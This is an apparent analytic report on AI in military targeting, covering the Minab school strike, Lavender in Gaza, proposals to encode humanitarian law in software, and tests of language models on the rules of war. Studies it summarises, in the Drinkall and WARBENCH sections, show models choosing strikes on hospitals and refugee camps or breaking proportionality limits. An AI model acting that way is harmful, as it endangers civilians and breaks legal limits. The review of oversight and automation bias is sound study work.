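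Even such a list would test only detection, not weapon choice. The investigation's best-documented case is from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was about who was in it. A detector trained to find vehicles can improve at that task without improving at identifying the people inside them.

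### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, according to a CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Airwars puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100 and has recorded victims by name and age (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). President Trump tried to deny American responsibility, but officials told reporters about preliminary findings that contradicted him, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

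These findings point to faulty data. KSL reports that U.S. Central Command had built the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school's building had once been part of the base. If staff believed the building was still military, they would have estimated close to zero civilian deaths, so no weight on those deaths would have helped. A better pairing would not have helped either, because a smaller or more accurate weapon aimed at an occupied school would still have killed children. Minab is therefore poor evidence for the thesis about weapon choice, though it involved one of the best-known AI targeting systems.

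Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. They said the language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

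A later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relays a CNN story based on three sources. They said alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had marked the intelligence as years old and in need of checking. They also said officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike. If so, the record was wrong, but people decided to go ahead after the system had flagged that it might be.

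That decision was partly a matter of policy, because somebody judged that speed was worth the risk of using old intelligence. It may also reveal a gap in the specification. A casualty estimate that treats the identification as certain does not rise as the record gets older. A program could include the age of the intelligence in the estimate, or refuse to schedule the target until someone had checked it. An alert alone leaves the score unchanged and depends on a person having time to act.

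Staff may have had too little time to recheck the targets. If they can recheck 100 records a day, they can check every target when forces strike 100 a day, but only a tenth of them when forces strike 1,000. Faster software could cause harm this way even if its pairing formula had no fault, though no published finding shows that this happened on the first day of the war.

Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to verify a target covers both outdated records and ignored warnings, so the legal argument does not depend on whether data or policy was at fault. Officials have said little. The Defense Intelligence Agency referred questions to the Pentagon, which cited the investigation. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official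 attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent (2026) saw no justification for withholding an unclassified account. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The platform's records could resolve most of this. They should show whether an alert appeared on this target, who dismissed it, and whether the software would have allowed a block instead. If staff dismissed nearly every alert that day, the cause was a general policy of speed, but if they checked most of the flagged targets and missed this one, it was closer to an ordinary mistake.

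### Casualty limits and unguided bombs in Gaza

The reports from Gaza are more relevant to pairing because they concern which weapon the Israeli military used against which kind of target. In *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Two said that the military allowed strikes on low-ranking suspects that were each expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a senior commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100. The officers also said that the military preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking suspects, and one explained that expensive bombs were in short supply and should not be wasted on unimportant people.

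Lavender, as the officers described it, selected people and not weapons. The pairing rule came from the military, and nothing in the article shows that an optimizer applied it. Still, a simple formula would produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program subtracts the cost of the weapon from the expected value destroyed and allows up to 15 civilian deaths per strike:

| | Guided bomb | Unguided bomb |
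|---|---|---|
| Kill probability | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cost, in target-value points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 12 |
| Score for a low-ranking target worth 1 | 0.4 | **0.7** |
| Score for a senior target worth 10 | **8.5** | 7.9 |

The program sends the guided bomb to the senior target and the unguided one to the low-ranking target, where it is expected to kill three times as many civilians. Both options are within the limit, and the program applies no penalty to deaths below it. Lowering the limit to 10 or subtracting 0.04 points per death would make the program use the guided bomb on both targets. The thesis predicts this fault, but officers following a rule of thumb would produce it as easily as software. The pattern of strikes alone can't show whether anyone overlooked the extra deaths or accepted them.

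Other reporting suggests that commanders knowingly accepted the risk to civilians. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024) describes an order issued on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. Limits in earlier wars were lower, and often zero. Because commanders set the new limit in a written order, it was a deliberate choice rather than a programmer's oversight. The evidence linking a target's rank to the use of unguided bombs is weaker. CNN's *Nearly half of the Israeli munitions dropped on Gaza are imprecise ‘dumb bombs’* (2023) reports an American intelligence assessment that 40 to 45% of about 29,000 air-to-ground munitions had been unguided. This confirms heavy use of such bombs but does not show which targets they hit.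 One U.S. official also told CNN that Israeli pilots were thought to release them in a dive, which makes them more accurate.

Faulty data may have added to the harm. Abraham's sources said the software estimated how many people were in a house by reducing its pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. A house with 10 residents in a half-empty district would count as 5. If two displaced families had moved in, the true figure might be 20, and a strike that appeared well under the limit would exceed it. Abraham also reports that the military knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten.

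The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that officers assess every target individually, that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds. It acknowledged to Kingsley and colleagues that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its methods were lawful.

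The shortage of guided bombs matters legally as well as for explaining why units used unguided ones, because the need to save guided bombs for later targets can affect whether using one was feasible. Stock records would show how many guided bombs were available on the day of each strike. If units used unguided bombs on low-ranking targets in crowded buildings while guided ones were plentiful, scarcity could not be the reason. If guided bombs were scarce, the records of later strikes would show whether the military used those it had saved where civilians were most at risk or where the targets ranked highest.

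Changes in the limit provide another test. Kingsley and colleagues report that in November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. If the targeting software stayed the same and expected deaths per strike fell at once, the order was controlling the outcome. To check this, a researcher would need the estimates made before each strike, because actual deaths also depended on where the fighting was and how many people had fled.

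## Legal rules in software and human review

An order that limits civilian harm takes effect only when someone applies it to a particular strike. Researchers have proposed several programs that would apply such limits, and the legal rules behind them, before recommending or carrying out an attack. Armed forces mostly rely on a person to catch what the software left out.

### Legal rules as code

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known early proposal in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin's "ethical governor" stands between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or if no order calls for it. Otherwise, it searches for a combination of weapon, aiming pattern and firing position that would probably destroy the target with little enough harm to civilians given the target's importance.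 If no combination is acceptable, the robot may not fire. People write the rules and state the target's importance, while sensors and weapons data supply the other inputs.

Arkin compares harm with advantage using a grid with five levels on one side and four on the other. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, objects that such grids only move the vagueness, because people then argue about whether the harm is "moderate" or "substantial" instead of whether it is "excessive".

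*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a more detailed design. Each legal test has its own module, so a commander could delegate one test to software and keep the others. One module lists the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery. Another removes attacks on unlawful targets, and the design assumes that this module works. Further modules predict the results of each remaining attack and score them for military advantage and civilian welfare. The software then tests every attack for proportionality, least harm, compliance with weapons treaties and the commander's minimum goals. It also compares targets that offer equal advantage, as Article 57(3) requires. Finally, it ranks the attacks that pass every test by military advantage.

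Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, had already based the two main tests on the ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. An attack is proportionate if its ratio is no higher than a limit *p*, equivalent to *k* in the earlier formula, and the least-harm test selects the attack with the lowest ratio. The commander supplies the minimum goals. Designers either write formulas for harm and advantage or train a model on outcomes that people have scored. No particular person is assigned to set *p*, and the surveyed officers and academics could not agree on its value.

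The least-harm test doesn't always select the least harmful attack. Suppose a bomb would bring 9 points of advantage and two deaths, and a missile 4 points and one death. If either would meet the mission's needs, the law favours the missile, but the bomb has the lower ratio of deaths to advantage (0.22 against 0.25), so the test selects it.

The modules can also together reject every attack, because the software runs each test on the full list. Suppose the commander needs at least 5 points. A small drone offers 2 points and 0.1 deaths, and a missile offers 8 points and one death. The drone misses the commander's minimum, and the missile fails the ratio test because the drone has a better ratio. The software then reports that no lawful attack could achieve the goal. Removing the attacks that miss the minimum before looking for the best ratio would fix this.

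A third problem is that the method Zurek and colleagues propose can ignore rare disasters, because it counts only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening. If the designer sets the cut-off at 5%, the calculation omits a 3% chance of a secondary explosion that kills 70 people, although this amounts to 2.1 expected deaths.

Zając doubts that software will be able to judge proportionality in the foreseeable future and proposes that people do it beforehand for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying an ordinary tank in a given sector. The weapon would estimate the harm of each strike and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that limit. The method applies only to military hardware in conventional war. Commanders would still judge important targets one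 by one, and much air and naval combat would need no limit because no civilians are near.

The limit reflects the value of destroying a tank almost anywhere and ignores any extra value a particular tank has at a particular moment. Zając therefore expects these weapons to hold back more often than soldiers would. An exception is abandoned tanks, which a weapon may fail to recognise. If one tank in four is abandoned and worth nothing, the average advantage is a quarter lower, and a limit of four deaths should fall to three.

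In *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, Maathuis uses evolutionary search to find a policy for judging strikes. Levels of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage define 54 situations, and a policy labels each proportional or disproportional. The program starts with 50 to 100 random policies and gives each a point for every label that matches a table of expert rules. Within 120 generations, one policy matched the table in all 54 situations. When psychological harm was added, the best policy scored 52 after 250 generations.

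These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program already had the experts' table and Maathuis tested it on the same 54 situations. Copying the table would have scored 54 at once, and the search adds no judgment that the experts had not already made. A harder test would hide some of their answers and check whether the program could work them out.

| Proposal | What the software takes in | Who decides how much harm is acceptable |
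|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Rules, orders, the target's importance, sensor and weapons data | Designers, through the grid; commanders, by rating the target |
| Zurek and colleagues | Possible attacks, predicted results, scores for harm and advantage | Whoever sets *p*, which the design leaves open |
| Zając | Type of hardware, sector, estimated harm | Commanders and their staffs, every few days |
| Maathuis | Levels of harm and advantage | The experts who wrote the table |

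### The quarrel over numbers

All these designs require someone to rate harm and advantage on scales that a program can compare. Critics object that the two have no common unit. Zając quotes the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote that nobody can state "that a factory is worth x civilians". Other critics worry more about how numbers affect the people who use them. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argued in 2025 that decision-support software can reduce proportionality, which calls for judgment, to a calculation based on whatever the software can count. The ICRC holds that such software may support the judgments the law requires of people but must not replace them.

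Zając replies that commanders already make this comparison whenever they approve a strike that may kill civilians. Reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is usually excessive and that killing one civilian usually isn't. A limit between those figures is imprecise, but so is the judgment it replaces. A vague standard also tends to favour the attacker, because the officer who wants the strike usually decides how much harm is too much.

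Written limits can reveal inconsistencies between headquarters. Suppose one headquarters accepts up to three deaths to destroy a tank, and another accepts only one for the same kind of tank. The first approves a strike that would kill three people, and the second refuses one that would kill two. Reversing both decisions would destroy the same number of tanks with one fewer death. A reviewer who sees both limits can point this out, but could not if each commander decided by feel.

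This reply answers only part of the objection. Commanders do compare harm with advantage, but they may not apply a fixed rate. A person can accept one strike and reject another for reasons that no single number captures, such as whether the people at risk could leave. Zając also compares the limits to medical triage and to governments' formulas for distributing COVID vaccines. Those formulas share out a benefit among people who all need it, while a limit on deaths per tank trades some people's lives for other people's military gain.

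Inspection also requires someone outside the chain of command to see the numbers, which armed forces usually keep secret. People also don't always use a limit as intended. In Gersten's account of the American casualty thresholds, an estimate below the limit counted as permission to strike. The objection is therefore weakest against a number that rules strikes out and strongest against one that lets a strike go ahead without anyone judging it, and Zając's proposal uses the same number for both purposes.

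### Language models and the rules of war

A language model doesn't need a formula for proportionality, because it can read the rules as people wrote them. Autenrieb and Ostermann already propose using a language model to assign interceptors to threats. But a model that can state the rules won't necessarily follow them.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4% correct, and the weakest model scored 81.1%. One question is about the limits on an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without determining whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

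Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked at what models do. In each simulation, six fictional countries, all run by the same model, went through a 14-turn crisis, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

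| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Results differed more clearly between models than between the three regions in which Drinkall set the crisis. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stops after one decision could miss part of the problem.

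As a baseline for these results, random choices would produce about 42 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, in which six countries each make three choices on each of 14 turns, or 252 in total. Even LLaMA-3.1 avoided such strikes most of the time, but any deliberate attack on a refugee camp is unlawful, no matter how many the model avoided. Drinkall had no human players for comparison and acknowledges that a list of options in which half were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures depend on the target and not on the weapon, so the test does not show whether a model would choose the less harmful of two weapons.

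GPT-4o, which was given both tests, answered 95% of the questions correctly in the first but attacked a civilian target in about one simulation in three in the second. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a high score on the first test doesn't guarantee good conduct in the second.

A newer paper, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military lawyers turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models used to grade the nine models' plans. The compliance score is the percentage of times a plan respected a legal limit that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that could run on a laptop in the field scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. When the researchers compressed one of these to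 save memory, its score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

Two of the top three models were also graders, so the ranking at the top is less certain than the gap between large and small models. Newer models have since replaced the ones at the top. Even 92% would be low for a tool in constant use. If a model stays within each limit 92% of the time and its failures are independent, it has an 81% chance of at least one violation in 20 such decisions.

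Li and colleagues also recorded whether each model mentioned the legal limits that applied. Models that mentioned more limits broke fewer of them. The researchers conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a limit rather than knowingly ignoring it. Larger models both mention more limits and break fewer, so the correlation is only suggestive. If the conclusion is right, these failures resemble those caused by an objective with a missing term, and a reviewer who notices what the model missed could prevent many of them.

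### What a reviewer needs

A human reviewer can account for a consideration that the formula omits without changing the formula. An officer who knows that a clinic across the road from the target has reopened can reject the recommended bomb even if the software has no field for clinics. The law also assumes that someone can do this. As Zurek and colleagues note, commanders remain responsible for an attack however much of the work they delegate. But reviewers can correct a recommendation only if they have enough time, the right information and real freedom to refuse it.

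A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff can divide the work, so twenty people working twelve hours each would have about 14 minutes per target. If a proper check takes half an hour, a thousand targets require 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A single commander who must approve every strike can't divide the work and has at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Staff can reduce the load by studying many of a war's first targets months in advance, but someone must still check that nothing has changed.

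More time won't help a reviewer who can't see the alternatives. If the software shows only the 12.8 plan, with its eight expected deaths, the reviewer may in good faith judge the attack proportionate. Only a reviewer who also sees the 12.6 plan has a reason to object. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon requires comparing options, so a reviewer can't fulfill it when shown only one plan.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use in its ranking, such as a recent image, the age of each record and a note of what the harm estimate excludes. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, the review repeats the software's mistake.

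A reviewer's freedom to refuse a strike depends on how difficult refusing is. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation and a call from a superior, a tired officer will approve doubtful cases. A force can measure whether reviewers reject bad recommendations by adding known mistakes to the queue, such as a school with a false military label, and counting how many they reject. A low refusal rate alone is weak evidence that refusing is too difficult, because the recommendations may be good.

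Software can also simulate the review itself. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a person and an AI system spending an hour assessing a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. For the first half hour, trust and skill rise and the expected military advantage slightly outweighs the harm. Trust then collapses, the AI system loses its authority, and the advantage falls below zero. But the equations make military advantage depend partly on the AI system's authority, so the attack becomes less valuable by assumption when the system loses authority, and this result tells us little about real teams.

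### Do people defer to the machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The best evidence about it in future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

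In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. About half of those rounds contained correct advice, which couldn't mislead anyone. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for skill and knowledge of AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to trust their own judgment. The adjustment should remove some of the effect of this skill difference, but perhaps not all.

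Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which suggests that distrust is the bigger problem, but the figure is probably misleading. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who kept a first answer that already matched the correct advice.

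The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider this a healthy response, because well-tested systems are usually more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and officers who respond the same way could be misled by a manufacturer's assurances.

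The experiment probably understates deference in practice. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a ranking usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also could measure only errors that come from following wrong advice, not failures to act when software raises no alarm. A missing term causes the second kind of error, because a ranking that does not account for the clinic contains no false statement about it for the reviewer to reject.

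More accurate software can make human review less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers miss 20% of the errors, so 20 get through. An improved tool gets 40 wrong, but if reviewers trust it so much that they miss 60% of the errors, 24 get through.

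People can also overrule software that is right. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Adding a person helps only if that person is more likely to correct the software's mistakes than to introduce new ones.

### Leaving the choice open

Software can also leave the trade-off to the commander by showing several plans and the drawbacks of each. Research on automated driving offers one reason to do this. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) points out that designers often struggle to choose weights before they have seen the solutions, and compares Pareto fronts instead.

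A front shows only the goals that someone has put into it, so the published fronts of Norkin and Huang and colleagues would tell a commander nothing about civilians. A front is also only as good as its estimates. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) warns that an error in the model can distort the entire trade-off that a decision-maker sees. In the two-target example, suppose the staff has missed five people near target A who are within reach of the large weapon but not the small one:

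| Plan | Value destroyed | Estimated deaths | True expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small on A | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on A | 9.8 | 1 | 6 |
| Large on A, small on B | 12.6 | 2 | 7 |
| Large on B, small on A | 12.8 | 8 | 8 |

The 12.6 plan would kill seven people, although it looks favorable on the estimates. A commander who had accepted two deaths might have chosen to fire only the small weapon.

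"Fire nothing" isn't on this front, and it won't be on any front if the staff can find a useful attack estimated to cause no deaths. A designer who wants commanders to consider holding fire therefore has to add that option to the list regardless of its score.

The software could always show at least three entries: the plan with the highest value, the least harmful plan that achieves the commander's minimum, and no strike. For the invented command post, these would be the large bomb with six deaths, the missiles with one death, and a note on what the enemy brigade could do if the post survived. Someone who picked the bomb would have to reject the missiles knowingly and could record the reason, perhaps that the post will move before the missiles can arrive. No published experiment appears to have tested such a list on military staffs. Officers might learn to click past "no strike", as people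 do with any warning that is always there. Asking them to choose before they see the software's preference, as the West Point experiment did, might reduce that risk.

A more ambitious design treats the written objective as evidence of what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as *inverse reward design*. In their example, a designer tells a robot how much to value grass and dirt but never mentions lava, because the test area has none. When the robot later meets lava, it considers what else the designer might have wanted and takes a route around it.

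In weapon pairing, the program might assign equal chances to two explanations for a formula that leaves out deaths. Either staff have already dealt with civilian harm elsewhere, so the right weight is zero, or they forgot it and would want a weight of 0.1 points per death. The average weight is 0.05, which gives the two best plans scores of

$$12.8 - 0.05 \times 8 = 12.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 12.6 - 0.05 \times 2 = 12.5.$$

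The program would switch to the less harmful plan even though nobody had told it to count deaths. Better still, it could stop and ask what weight to give them, because weights of zero and 0.1 lead to different plans. If it were unsure only whether the weight was 0.05 or 2, it would have no reason to ask, because both lead to the same plan.

No published assignment model seems to work this way, and the method has limits. Someone must choose the possible weights and assign each a probability. If commanders have deliberately accepted the civilian deaths, they will confirm the formula and the program will carry it out. The program also needs an estimate of civilian deaths before it can apply uncertain weights to them. If its data do not show that a hospital depends on a targeted substation, it has no basis for asking about the patients.
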